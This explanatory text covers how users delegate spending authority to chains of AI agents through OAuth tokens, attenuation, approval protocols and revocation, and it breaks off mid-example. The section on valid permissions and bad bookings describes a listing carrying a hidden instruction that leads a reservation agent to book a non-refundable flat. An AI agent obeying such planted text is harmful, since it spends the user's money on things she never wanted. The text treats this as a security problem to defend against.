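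Later drafts also name both the user and the agent within OAuth, but they don't use the three-token format. Kasselman and colleagues put both names into one ordinary access token, which is easier for existing services to handle. Liu and colleagues use a signed record of what the user confirmed, which is closer to the delegation token. Work on translating ordinary language into rules has progressed the least.

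Tobin South also led the OpenID Foundation's white paper of October 2025, which had contributors from many companies. For agents already in use, the paper recommends OAuth 2.1 and a company's existing identity systems over custom solutions. It also recommends that agents act by explicit delegation instead of impersonating their users. For the longer term, it lists problems that existing standards don't solve, such as agents that serve several people at once and users who get so many requests for approval that they approve them without reading.

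Parts of this programme have since appeared in other work, but it is hard to say how much the white paper contributed. Jeff Lombardo, one of South's co-authors, later wrote the AIMS draft with Pieter Kasselman. But Parecki and colleagues already had a working-group draft of their cross-company grant the month the white paper came out. A year later, delegated identity for agents was still only a plan in the Model Context Protocol's roadmap.

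The OpenID Foundation, which produced the white paper, told the US standards agency NIST in March 2026 that most organisations still manage agents with makeshift methods, such as hand-kept access lists and unsigned credentials (*OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security*, 2026). It asked for guidance that points companies to emerging standards and warned against detailed mandates, arguing that teams tend to skip steps when they find security rules too burdensome.

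## Passing authority from one agent to another

After buying the $340 flight, the booking agent has $260 left of the traveller's $600. It holds back $10 for the city tax and lets a second agent, run by a room-search company, spend up to $250 on a hotel. This hotel agent can find rooms but cannot reserve them, so it calls a third company's reservation agent, which sends the booking to the small hotel in Lisbon.

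The traveller has approved only the booking agent. The other two agents need some of her authority to do their part, but neither should get more authority than the previous agent passed on. The hotel receives a request from a company the traveller has never heard of, and it should be able to find out who started the chain of requests.

If the booking agent passed its own access token along the chain of agents, the hotel would attribute the request to the booking agent, and two more companies would hold a token worth $600. Kasselman and colleagues, like the Model Context Protocol, rule out this kind of forwarding for tools.

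### Trading one token for another

With OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693), each agent can instead trade the token it received for one of its own. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the companies trust an authorisation server at the travel company. (Without a shared server, they would also need cross-company grants like the ones employers use for outside services.) The exchanges could then go like this:

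1. The booking agent trades its token for one that works only at the hotel agent and has a limit of $250.
2. The booking agent calls the hotel agent and presents this token.
3. The hotel agent sends the token to the authorisation server as the `subject_token`, which shows whose authority it wants to use. It adds its own credential as the `actor_token`, which shows who is asking.
4. The server checks both and issues a token that works only at the reservation agent.
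5. The reservation agent makes the same kind of exchange to get a token for the hotel's server, then sends the booking.

The last token could contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.travel.example",
  "sub": "traveller-305",
  "aud": "https://api.hotel.example",
  "exp": 1796473200,
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "room_purchase",
      "max_amount": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "250.00" }
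    }
  ],
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://reserve.example/reservation-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "https://rooms.example/hotel-agent",
      "act": {
        "sub": "https://travel.example/booking-agent"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The `act` fields run backwards in time. The outermost one names the agent that is making the request now, and the innermost one names the agent that began the chain. RFC 8693 lets the hotel base its decision on only some of this:

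| Part of the token | Content | May it affect the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | The traveller | Yes |
| `aud`, `exp` | This hotel, until a certain time | Yes |
| `authorization_details` | A room for at most $250 | Yes |
| Outermost `act` | The reservation agent | Yes |
| Nested `act` fields | The hotel agent and the booking agent | No, they are "informational only" |

Under the standard, the hotel may refuse the reservation agent because of past trouble with that agent, but not because the hotel distrusts the room-search company in the middle. The hotel can rely on the token to identify the traveller. It may use the name of the agent that began the chain only for logging.

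The authorisation server signs the token as a whole, so nobody can change the names afterwards, but the standard does not require the agents to sign their own steps. The hotel therefore has to trust the server's record of the earlier steps. The server also has to decide by its own rules whether the two tokens in an exchange belong together. If an attacker steals the traveller's token and presents it with the credential of an unrelated agent, a server that does not check this properly would issue a correctly signed token for a chain she never started. An optional field called `may_act` can prevent this by naming the party allowed to act for her.

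Even an accurate chain can be confusing to read, because an agent that exchanges a token twice, for example to change the recipient and then to narrow the permission, can appear twice in the nesting.

### Attenuation

Under a rule engineers call attenuation, authority can shrink at each step but never grow. In the example, the booking agent has a limit of $600 and gives the hotel agent a limit of $250, so the hotel agent can pass on $250 or less. The rule also applies to other conditions. If the hotel agent may book only in Lisbon, it cannot authorise the reservation agent to book in Porto.

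Suppose the reservation agent finds a room for $300 and tries to book it. What happens depends on which token it has:

| What the reservation agent does | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the booking agent's original token, which someone has forwarded | $600 | The hotel accepts, and the trip costs $640 |
| Uses the token it received through the exchanges | $250 | The hotel refuses |
| Asks the authorisation server to replace its $250 token with a $300 one | $250 | The server refuses |

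The original token does not protect the traveller, because the $300 room is within its $600 limit and the hotel does not know about the flight. With attenuation, the reservation agent has to pass the request back up the chain. The booking agent has only $260 left, so only the traveller can approve the room. In the framework that Liu and colleagues propose, the hotel can state in its refusal what permission the booking requires and whether the traveller has to consent, so that the agent can ask for the right thing.

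RFC 8693 leaves it to the authorisation server to enforce attenuation. Liu and colleagues include this check among their additions to the RFC. A server can easily compare $250 with $300, but their framework expresses permissions as Rego rules. The server would have a much harder time establishing that one set of rules never allows anything that another forbids, especially when the rules depend on several conditions at once.

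Attenuation also does not limit the total when a chain branches. If the booking agent starts two hotel agents and gives each a $250 limit, neither can spend more than the booking agent's own limit, but together they can spend $500. As with the limit for the whole trip, the booking agent has to split the budget or some service has to keep a running total.

### Transaction tokens

The hotel's booking system may consist of many small services, such as one that holds the room, one that charges the card and one that sends the confirmation. If they pass the access token around, it may end up in a log file or crash report. Kasselman and colleagues warn that an attacker who finds it there can start a new transaction for a larger amount. A token with a $250 limit still allows more than a $240 booking requires.

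They recommend that the system exchange the access token for a transaction token as soon as the request arrives. The transaction token contains the identity information, details of the caller such as its internet address, the transaction details and a unique transaction number. For the $240 room, the card service would receive a token specifying $240. An attacker who copies the token cannot use it to charge $250, book a second room or log in as if it were an access token. The token also expires quickly.

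If one of the hotel's services has to call an outside company, it can trade the transaction token for a new access token through Token Exchange. A chain can therefore alternate, using access tokens between companies and transaction tokens within them. Transaction tokens are still an Internet-Draft. Liu and colleagues see them as a complement to their own framework, in which a person's consent starts the chain and tokens can last for hours instead of minutes.

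### Valid permissions, bad booking

Suppose the reservation agent searches a booking platform that the authorisation server trusts. One listing, for a flat near the castle, contains a hidden instruction for AI assistants to book it immediately, without a right to cancel, for $249. The model follows the instruction, and the reservation agent obtains a token. Every name in the chain is genuine and the price is within the limit, so the platform accepts the booking and the traveller pays for a flat that may not exist.

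Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone who lacks its legitimate authority has tricked it into using that authority. A correct chain does not prevent this, since the signatures only establish who passed which permission to whom, not why the last agent chose this flat. A transaction token would protect the fraudulent booking from tampering just as it would an honest one.

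Long chains make the problem worse because authority passes down the chain while text passes back up. The reservation agent reports to the hotel agent, which reports to the booking agent, and each report enters the receiving model's context. An instruction hidden in the listing can travel in these reports. The booking agent may have access to the traveller's email and passport details, which the reservation agent never received. Attenuation limits what the reservation agent can do by itself, but its report can still lead a more powerful agent to act beyond those limits.

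Liu and colleagues treat the agent's program as trusted and its language model as untrusted. The model can suggest an operation, but the operation goes ahead only if a policy the user has approved allows it. Here the policy limits the traveller's loss to $250. A stricter policy could also require a refundable room or a hotel from a fixed list. But the traveller would have to think of each extra condition beforehand, and she started the agent to avoid that kind of work.

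### Drafts for longer chains

Several groups of engineers have proposed ways to make the earlier steps of a delegation chain reliable enough to use, but none of these proposals is a standard.

The framework by Liu and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, adds a field called `delegation_chain` to the token. When the booking agent passes authority to the hotel agent, it signs a record of who is delegating to whom, when, and under what policy. It sends this record and its own token to the authorisation server. The server checks the signature, the token and the hotel agent's identity, and confirms that the new policy is no broader than the old one. It then adds its own signature and issues the hotel agent's token. A service that receives the token checks both signatures for every delegation in the chain. The booking agent cannot widen the permission by itself or later deny having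 passed it on.

Each record can also point to the signed evidence of the traveller's consent. The server may copy this evidence into the new token, include only a reference to it or leave it out. Liu and colleagues recommend copying it when the new policy is narrower. They also want servers to limit the length of a chain, and they warn that the traveller's consent may be quite old by the time the last agent acts. A company should therefore decide how old consent may be before an agent has to ask for it again.

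Including all the evidence and policies can make a token too large for the header of a web request, so a service may have to fetch some of the content separately. When a chain crosses companies, the last service has to trust the signing key of every authorisation server along the way, which the small hotel in Lisbon is unlikely to have arranged. The framework also accepts agents that issue their own identities, for testing and low-trust uses, but a signature from such an agent proves little about who operates it.

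Yao (2025), of China Mobile, takes a different approach in *Further considerations on AI Agent Authentication and Authorization Based on OAuth Extension*. In this design, the agent that represents the user always deals with the authorisation server, even if another agent does the work. Suppose the hotel agent needs the traveller's loyalty account to get a discount:

1. The hotel agent asks for access to the account and receives a grant, which is not yet a token.
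2. The hotel agent sends the grant back to the booking agent.
3. The booking agent exchanges the grant for an access token at the authorisation server.
4. The booking agent passes the token to the hotel agent, which uses it.

The booking agent sees every request for the traveller's data, so it can refuse one that has nothing to do with the trip. But the access token then passes between agents, and Yao acknowledges that an intermediary could copy and reuse it. The draft suggests short lifetimes, narrow permissions and tokens that only a particular sender can use. For the last measure, the server has to know beforehand which agent will use the token, because the hotel agent cannot use a token tied to the booking agent's key.

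Yao also requires the agents to trust each other before they start. Within one network or application, the operator could vouch for them. Trust across companies would require an open platform that issues agent identifiers, but the draft does not define those identifiers. The user, or an agent that itself owns the data, decides whether to consent, though Yao expects that agents might one day consent for their users within limits. The October 2025 version was set to expire on 23 April 2026.

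*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the `act` field and defines six ways of carrying a chain through successive exchanges. They differ in whether a service sees the whole path, part of it or only the current agent, and in whether the path is only declared or also verified. The hotel could then learn that the chain is intact without learning the name of the room-search company. Liu and colleagues raise the same privacy concern, that a full chain can reveal which companies work together.

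*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) covers chains that pass through several kinds of token. In the trip example, the names might move from an access token to a cross-company grant and then to a transaction token. Existing specifications do not define a consistent way to represent the acting party in all three, so a name can get lost or change meaning along the way. McGuinness also proposes a way to state each actor's type.

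All of these drafts build on OAuth, but some steps in a real chain may not use it. Sweeney (2026), an engineer who commented on a related proposal, asked for guidance on chains in which some steps rely on cookies, API keys or a company's own session tokens. If the small hotel accepts only an API key, it never receives a signed chain.

### Audit trails across organisations

When the traveller disputes the $249 booking, an investigator has to reconstruct what happened from several companies' records. The travel company knows what she asked for, the room-search company knows which options its agent considered, and the reservation company knows which listing its agent read. Kasselman and colleagues require each organisation to keep durable, tamper-evident logs of its authorisation decisions. They recommend that services log an identifier or a hash instead of the full token, so that thieves cannot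 steal tokens from the logs. But every exchange produces a new token, so the companies' entries for the same booking may have no identifier or hash in common.

*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) reports that existing standards lack a shared way to connect a user's intent with the delegation chain and the resulting actions. System logs, tracing tools and authorisation systems each record only part of this information. Permissions may also change during a task, so an investigator needs to know what an agent was allowed to do when it acted.

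In May 2026, Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson and Henk Birkholz sketched a solution in an individual draft, *Agent Auditing Architecture*. Companies would keep audit records in a common format and pass along enough context to link them. The draft also uses receipts from transparency services, which can show later that a record existed and that nobody has changed it.

Kühlewind and Birkholz proposed a new IETF working group at the same time. Their draft charter covers interactions with users, such as prompts and approvals, and interactions with systems, such as tool calls and hand-overs to other agents. The group would not set auditing policies or define what counts as compliance. It would produce four kinds of documents:

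| Document | Planned status |
|---|---|
| An architecture with roles, trust relationships and data flows | Informational |
| Data models for actions, agent identities, delegation and changing permissions | Standards Track |
| Extensions to protocols such as HTTP and OAuth that carry audit information | Standards Track |
| Advice on secure and private operation | Informational or Best Current Practice |

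Kühlewind requested a session for May's idea at the IETF's summer meeting and expected about 100 people, but the IETF declined the request on 6 July. The session took place in San Francisco in November instead. It was a "Birds of a Feather" meeting, which engineers hold to find out whether a problem is clear enough and attracts enough interest to justify a working group.

According to the IETF's agenda, the chairs ruled out presentations of solution drafts. Kühlewind was to explain how auditing differs from ordinary logging. Other speakers had five minutes each for the cases of an individual user, a company that sets up cloud services, and the auditing of audio and text. The chairs reserved 30 of the 90 minutes for open discussion of the scope and charter, and ten for questions to gauge support. Flanagan, who wrote about the San Francisco meetings on 1 December, mentions the session but reports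 no decision to form a group. The IETF's leadership would make that decision, not the people in the room.

Tracing the traveller's original request through a series of agents is the most useful part of the plan, but also the most intrusive. An investigator can establish from tool calls alone that the reservation agent booked the flat, but needs the original request to establish that the traveller never wanted it. The tracing adds to the privacy risk that Flanagan sees in linking a person's activities.

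Liu and colleagues face the same difficulty with their evidence of consent. They advise companies to record an operation's identifier instead of a plain-language description, which might contain personal data. This protects the traveller's privacy but weakens the evidence, because an identifier does not prove what she read on the screen unless someone keeps the text it refers to. Companies that keep the text have to reconcile this with laws that let people demand the deletion of their data. It would probably be better for the travel company to store the text and for the token to contain only a reference to it. The hotel could then check that evidence of consent exists, and an investigator could ask the travel company for the text in a dispute.

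## Which decisions an agent may make without asking

The airline uses a token to check what it may accept from the booking agent, but the token does not show which choices the traveller wanted to leave to the agent. Suppose the token lets the agent buy any fare, but the traveller has told it to choose only refundable ones. The $340 flight is refundable, and the airline then releases a non-refundable seat for $290. The airline would sell the agent either seat, but the agent may choose only the $340 one.

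A decision right is the authority to settle a matter without asking a person first. An agent can have a permission without the matching decision right, as with the $290 seat. It can also have a decision right without the permission to act on it. For example, the traveller may leave the choice of hotel entirely to the agent, but the agent still needs a token to book on the hotel's website.

How reliably a limit works depends on where it is kept. If "refundable only" appears just in the model's instructions, the model may overlook it, or text hidden on a web page may cause the model to ignore it. Instead, the agent's program can check the fare type before every purchase, or the airline's server can check the fare type against the token. On a work trip, the traveller's employer may also keep some decisions for itself, such as whether to buy a fare above economy.

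### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have long graded machines by how much they do on their own. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea work. The best-known descendant is SAE J3016, the scale for self-driving cars.

The international standard for AI in general is ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). It ranks systems by how far they work without outside intervention, from no automation through assistance and partial, conditional, high and full automation to autonomy. It reserves "autonomy" for systems that can change their own goal or intended domain of use without outside control. A booking agent that arranged the whole trip unaided would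 be fully automated but not autonomous, because the goal would still be the traveller's. bidt's *autonomous systems* points out that this contradicts several other definitions, which explicitly state that people set an autonomous system's goals beforehand.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, measure something else, namely how far the developer has designed the agent to work without its user. They name each of their five levels after the role that is left for the user. For the trip to Lisbon, the levels might look like this:

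| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The traveller plans and books. The agent summarises fare rules or suggests searches when she wants help. |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share the work. She picks the flight while the agent compares hotels, and she can take over its part at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks her which airlines and districts she prefers. |
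| 4 | Approver | The agent makes the choices. It stops only when it is stuck, needs a login or reaches an action that requires her approval. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent books everything. She can read its log and use an emergency off-switch. |

Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because the agent contacts the user at both. At level 3 it asks what she wants in a hotel, and at level 4 it picks one and asks her to approve it.

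Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is and how many tools it has. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unattended is highly autonomous in their sense, while a far more capable agent that consults its user before every action is not.

The labels do not mean the same thing on every scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one by Morris and colleagues in which "consultant" is the AI system's role at level 2. In Feng's scale, it is the user's role at level 3. A contract that called for "a consultant-level agent" could mean either.

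### Levels and controls

ISO/IEC 22989 only defines terms, so it does not require controls at any level. The documents that link controls to levels are proposals. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts Feng's levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) uses its own scale from 0 to 4 and gives each level a criterion that an outsider could check. At level 2, a system may only recommend actions from a fixed catalogue, and it logs every recommendation. At level 3, it may carry out actions of low or moderate importance, provided that the organisation has the capacity to handle everything the system refers back to people. It may carry out highly critical actions only at level 4, within a bounded domain.

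Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body, such as a government institute or a company, certify an agent's maximum level of autonomy in a particular environment. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it never acts above that level, and the body would run its own tests before issuing a certificate. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate.

The proposed test for an agent's level first runs it on a set of tasks with no user involved, then adds more and more help until it succeeds often enough. The level is set by the least help the agent needs. This makes the level depend on capability again. A badly made agent would fail the first round and be rated below level 5, even if its developer built it to act without ever asking anyone.

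A single level is also too coarse to define which decisions an agent may make. The traveller might want level 5 for searching, level 4 for buying a refundable ticket and level 3 for choosing the hotel. A higher level also doesn't always mean more risk. Feng and colleagues note that an agent that needs only one simple approval to do something dangerous is about as risky as one that needs none. They would let users at level 4 list the actions that require approval, and such a list is more useful here than the level itself.

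### Making an approval binding

Suppose the booking agent's app asks "Buy the non-refundable seat for $290?" and the traveller taps "yes". According to Kasselman and colleagues, her tap is not yet an authorisation. The airline never sees it, and a faulty or manipulated agent could report a tap that never happened. Before the agent uses the protected service, it must therefore tie her answer to a grant from the authorisation server that the airline can verify.

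The traveller may be nowhere near the agent when the question comes up. For such cases, Kasselman and colleagues point to Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID Foundation protocol that puts the question to the user on a separate device. It would work like this:

1. The agent program sends the authorisation server a request that identifies the traveller and the access it wants. It can add a short message for her to read.
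2. The server replies with a reference number and a time limit.
3. The server sends a notification to an authenticator app on her phone.
4. She confirms her identity on the phone and approves or refuses.
5. The agent program, which has been checking back with the reference number, receives either an access token or a refusal.

The agent never handles her password, and it cannot invent an approval because the server issues the token only after it receives her approval from her phone. But the short message in step 1 comes from the agent's side, so if a malicious web page has misled the model, the message could describe the $290 seat as refundable.

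### Approval in the middle of a task

CIBA also relies on the agent to recognise when it needs approval. Often the airline, not the agent, discovers halfway through the task that a purchase needs the traveller's explicit approval, and CIBA gives the airline no way to start the approval process. Kasselman and colleagues concede that the protocol fits these cases poorly and that engineers may have to specify something new.

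Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, let the service ask instead. Kasselman is one of the co-authors, and Lombardo describes the draft as a direct response to the gap in CIBA. If the airline's policy is to confirm every non-refundable sale, buying the $290 seat would go like this:

1. The agent asks the airline to sell it the seat, using the token it already has. The request states that the agent can handle a challenge.
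2. The airline's server holds back the sale and returns a signed challenge. This describes the purchase, gives the reason for asking, names the authorisation server that should deal with it and contains a transaction number.
3. The agent passes the challenge, unchanged, to the client, which in this draft is a separate component that talks to the authorisation server.
4. The client checks the signature. It can show the traveller the details before it sends the challenge on, so that she can decline to share them.
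5. The authorisation server checks the challenge, works out who has to approve the purchase and asks that person.
6. The client checks back every few seconds. Once the person has approved, it receives a token for this one purchase and gives it to the agent.
7. The agent repeats its request with the new token. The airline compares the token with the challenge and sells the seat.

The draft's example is a payment of £5,000 to a named company. The challenge is valid for five minutes and the resulting token for two minutes. The authorisation server may approve less than the challenge describes but never more. For important operations, the service should accept each token only once.

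Rosomakho and colleagues require the agent to pass on the challenge without substituting its own description, and they forbid the client and the server to base a decision on anything the agent adds. The traveller therefore reads the airline's account of the fare, even if the model has misunderstood it. This also applies when a second agent receives the challenge, because each agent in the chain must pass it back unaltered.

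Someone other than the traveller can approve, such as her employer's travel manager on a work trip. An organisation's policy system can also approve without asking anyone.

This design protects the traveller only when the service detects a reason to ask. An airline that routinely sells non-refundable seats has no reason to stop this sale unless it has received her preference in some form. The draft is also at an early stage, as it is the first version of an individual submission and is due to expire on 27 December 2026.

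### Purchase mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in September 2025 with the backing of more than 60 companies, is the most developed attempt to put a decision right into a form that machines can read. It uses mandates, which are signed statements of what a user has authorised. The first version had three types:

| Mandate | Purpose | Content for the trip |
|---|---|---|
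| Intent mandate | Lets the agent buy later, while the user is away | A flight and hotel in Lisbon for at most $600, refundable, valid until Friday |
| Cart mandate | Records the user's approval of one exact purchase | This flight, on these dates, for $340 |
| Payment mandate | Informs the card network and the bank | An agent took part in the purchase; the user was or was not present |

If the traveller is present, the airline signs the cart, committing itself to the price and terms, and she then signs it on her own device. Her signature is a binding approval of that one purchase and leaves the agent nothing to decide. If she is away, the agent may choose the flight within the conditions she has signed in the intent mandate.

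In the first version's data format, an intent mandate could specify whether the user still had to confirm the final cart, which is the simplest kind of decision right. It could also require refundable items, list the permitted sellers and set an expiry time. With such a mandate, the traveller could prove afterwards that she had not allowed the $290 seat. But the format had no separate field for a maximum price. Her $600 limit had to go into a description in ordinary language, which the agent wrote and the user confirmed, so a seller's software could not simply compare the price with the limit.

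Google's announcement included a similar trip, a flight and a hotel in Palm Springs for $700 in total. The agent would look for a combination within the budget and then book both at once. The traveller would not end up with a flight but no hotel, but would rely on the agent to add the two prices correctly.

### Singapore's framework

Mandates let a user record a limit but include no advice on where to set it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published such advice in January 2026 in its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, a voluntary guide for organisations that deploy agents.

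The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and system access before deploying it. It then advises them to define checkpoints where a person must approve the agent's actions, especially those that are irreversible or have serious consequences. It also warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too readily because it has worked well before, and recommends checking regularly whether human oversight still works.

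By this test, the $290 seat needs a checkpoint more than the refundable $340 seat, because the traveller can cancel the $340 flight if the agent has chosen badly. The framework doesn't specify how to implement the checkpoint, so a company could use CIBA, a signed challenge or a rule in the agent's own program.

### Approval at every step

A cautious company might require a person's approval before every action, and there are decent arguments for this. Feng and colleagues observe that simple errors can build up over many steps when no user intervenes. They also doubt that an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential, and an agent that always asks doesn't need to make that judgement. Each approval also records who agreed to which action.

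When an agent asks for permission too often, users learn to click "allow" just to keep the work moving. In August 2026 NIST warned of this "consent fatigue" and compared it to a known attack on logins, in which an attacker who already has the victim's password triggers repeated login prompts on the victim's phone until the victim approves one to make them stop.

The approvals are then worth little as evidence, since the log records consent to things that nobody considered. Feng and colleagues also worry that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit the user's inattention to gradually get approval for riskier actions.

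If booking the trip takes forty requests and two of them are purchases, asking the traveller to approve all forty will probably make her less careful about the two purchases. It seems better to enforce spending limits automatically and ask her only about purchases she cannot reverse. NIST notes that there may be no standards yet for how often an agent should ask.

### Approving a plan in advance

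The user could also approve the whole plan once, before the agent starts. NIST says AI companies are working on "flight plans" of this kind, which could reduce the number of requests and keep sensitive information out of the prompt. For the trip, the plan might be to buy one refundable flight for up to $340, reserve one room for up to $250 and keep $10 for the city tax.

*AAuth-Mission* (2026), an exploratory draft, describes a protocol in which a "Mission Authority" approves a mission that states the agent's goal and limits. The agent can then work across several services without asking at each step. The protocol is modelled on Mission Command, a military doctrine in which commanders set the objective and constraints and leave the execution to their units.

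OAuth has no obvious place for such an approval. *Mission bound oauth* explains that a token represents permission at one moment, for one client and one audience, but an agent may work through many steps, hand some of them to other software and resume after a pause. The post argues for something that lasts longer than a token but is more tightly limited than a permanent credential.

Another post on the same blog, *aauth now has a mission layer*, calls the AAuth work real progress but says an approved mission is still mostly text. It has some structured fields, but its scope depends on a written description. An airline's server can't easily test a purchase against a paragraph, so someone or something has to interpret the paragraph each time. The post also objects that one component has several roles and that every authorisation decision in the chain depends on it, so the agent can do nothing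 if that component fails.

Surprises can arise even with a well-structured plan. If the cheapest decent room in Lisbon costs $255, the agent has to ask the traveller unless the plan is loose enough to allow that price. A looser plan means fewer interruptions but leaves more decisions to the agent.

### From a mission to permissions

Someone still has to turn the traveller's words into a plan, a mandate or a token request. Kasselman and colleagues declare this step out of scope for their draft.

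Translating a traveller's request into conditions that a service can check requires judgement. Suppose she writes, "Three days in Lisbon for at most $600, refundable if possible." The agent has to decide how much extra to spend on a refundable fare and whether a cheaper room outside the city would still count as Lisbon for her. Each answer either becomes a condition that a service can check or is left for the model to apply. If the model takes $600 to be the limit for the flight alone, the traveller will receive a well-formed request to approve a $600 flight, and she will catch the mistake only if she reads it closely.

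## Taking authority back from an agent

The booking agent has bought the $340 flight and the hotel agent is looking for a room when the traveller decides to stay at home. She wants the agents to stop spending her money. Her authority is now spread over several tokens at several companies, and some or all of it can end in four ways.

| Way | What ends | Who starts it | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
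| Expiry | One token | Nobody; the time runs out | The expiry field in the token |
| Token revocation | One token, and sometimes others from the same approval | The agent's program or the authorisation server | OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation (2013) |
| Disabling an account | The agent's access to a service, for all its users | An administrator | SCIM; the version for agents is a draft |
| Withdrawal of consent | Everything this user has allowed this agent to do | The user | No common method; usually a settings page |

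If the travel company revokes a traveller's token, the agent can keep working for other customers, but it may also get a new token for her. If a hotel chain disables the agent's account, the agent can no longer book there for anyone. To stop the agent from acting for her without affecting other customers, the authorisation server has to cancel her approval, including any refresh token. Otherwise, the agent can get another access token.

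### Revoking a token

Under the OAuth revocation standard, the agent's program sends the token to the authorisation server and authenticates itself. The server checks that it issued the token to this program, then invalidates it. If the program sends a refresh token, the server should also cancel the access tokens that came from the same approval. This works well when the travel company is cleaning up after a trip, but a hijacked agent won't ask for its own token to be revoked. The authorisation server then has to revoke the token on its own initiative or on instruction from the traveller or an administrator.

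The airline may go on accepting a token after it has been revoked. The authorisation server records the revocation in its own database, and an airline server that checks signed tokens locally doesn't consult that database. Such a server accepts the token until the token expires.

The airline can avoid this by asking the authorisation server about every token, as it already has to do with tokens it can't read. The OAuth standard Token Introspection (2015) defines this query, and the server's reply includes `"active": true` or `"active": false`. But if the airline saves the replies to make fewer requests, it again accepts a revoked token for as long as it keeps them.

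### How many calls get through

An agent that makes two calls a second can make two more calls for every second the service keeps accepting its token after revocation.

| Arrangement | Time left after the revocation | Calls that still get through |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token, revoked after five minutes, checked locally | 55 minutes (3,300 seconds) | Up to 6,600 |
| Five-minute token, checked locally | At most 5 minutes (300 seconds) | At most 600 |
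| Any longer token, with a signal that the service enforces within ten seconds | 10 seconds | About 20 |
| Introspection on every call, without saved answers | Almost none | Calls already under way |

The figure for the five-minute token assumes that the authorisation server refuses to renew it. At that lifetime the agent would need 12 tokens an hour, whereas introspection on every call would add 7,200 requests an hour.

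"Short-lived" can describe either kind of token. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) uses the term for its own access tokens if they last no more than 60 minutes, so a token that lasts long enough for 6,600 calls would qualify.

The number of calls is also only a rough guide to the harm. Most of the 6,600 calls might be harmless searches, while one of the 20 could buy a non-refundable ticket.

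### Disabling the agent's account

Many companies use the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) to manage their employees' accounts at outside services. When someone leaves, the employer's identity system tells each service to disable or delete that person's account. Engineers want to do the same for agents. Two rival drafts came before the IETF's Montreal meeting in 2025, including Abbey and Cohen's *SCIM Agents and Agentic Applications Extension* (2025). By March 2026 their supporters were working to merge them, and the list of needs included "removing an agent from use", according to the IETF's *SCIM Agentic Schema Draft Consolidation Progress* (2026).

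The current proposal, *AI Agent Resource Extension for the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM)* (Wahl, Zollner and colleagues, 2026), gives each agent a record with a name, a unique identifier, an optional list of owners and a required field called `active`. An administrator's system disables the agent by setting `active` to false. But each service decides what setting it to false means, and the draft has no rule about tokens the agent already holds. It is an individual draft that expires on 7 December 2026.

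Kushwaha (2026), in *SCIM Agent Governance Extension*, another individual draft, proposes to fill this gap with more precise states. Three of them take access away:

| State | Meaning | Tokens already issued |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended | An administrator has paused the agent and can reactivate it | The service should revoke or suspend them |
| Quarantined | A security investigation is under way; nobody may change the record | The service must revoke them |
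| Archived | The agent's authority has ended for good | The service must revoke them |

Kushwaha added the quarantined state because a compromised agent can do a great deal between the first warning and an administrator's response. Freezing the record also preserves the evidence. An archived agent can never return under the same identity, so nobody can quietly restore authority that was withdrawn for a good reason. A company that still needs the agent should create a new one. The service should keep the old record for investigators. Sheffer asked for something similar in his review of the AIMS draft.

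An account record is a poor way to warn others quickly, because a service that wants to know about changes may have to keep asking for them. In May 2026 the IETF published a standard for sending these changes as messages, *System for Cross-Domain Identity Management (SCIM) Profile for Security Event Tokens (SETs)*, by Hunt, Cam-Winget and colleagues. It defines messages for creating, changing, deactivating and deleting an account. It is again up to the sender and the recipient to agree on exactly what "deactivate" means, and the recipient chooses how to respond.

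### Shared Signals

The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a more general way to send security warnings between companies. Tulshibagwale (2025) writes in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!* that the work behind it took more than six years and involved tens of companies. The framework and its two profiles became final specifications in September 2025, and products already use it. For example, SailPoint's *SharedSignalsFrameworkSSFService* documents a service that sends a message to end a user's sessions when certain details of the user's identity change.

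The sender, called a transmitter, is typically an identity provider or authorisation server. The subscriber, called a receiver, is often a service that relies on it. Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues (2025), in *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0*, describe how the two set up a stream of messages. If the hotel's booking system wanted warnings from the travel company's authorisation server, it would work like this:

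1. The hotel's system reads a file at a fixed location on the travel company's domain, which lists the addresses for managing streams and for fetching the company's public keys.
2. It asks for a stream and lists the types of events it can act on.
3. The travel company's server replies with the types it will send. Depending on the set-up, the stream covers all relevant users and agents or only those the hotel adds.
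4. When something happens, the server sends a signed message, or holds it until the hotel's system next asks for new ones.
5. The hotel's system checks the signature and decides what to do.

If the traveller withdraws her consent, the message could be:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.travel.example",
  "aud": "https://api.hotel.example",
  "jti": "msg-20417",
  "txn": "withdrawal-553",
  "iat": 1796472302,
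  "sub_id": {
    "format": "complex",
    "user": {
      "format": "iss_sub",
      "iss": "https://login.travel.example",
      "sub": "traveller-305"
    },
    "application": {
      "format": "iss_sub",
      "iss": "https://login.travel.example",
      "sub": "booking-agent"
    }
  },
  "events": {
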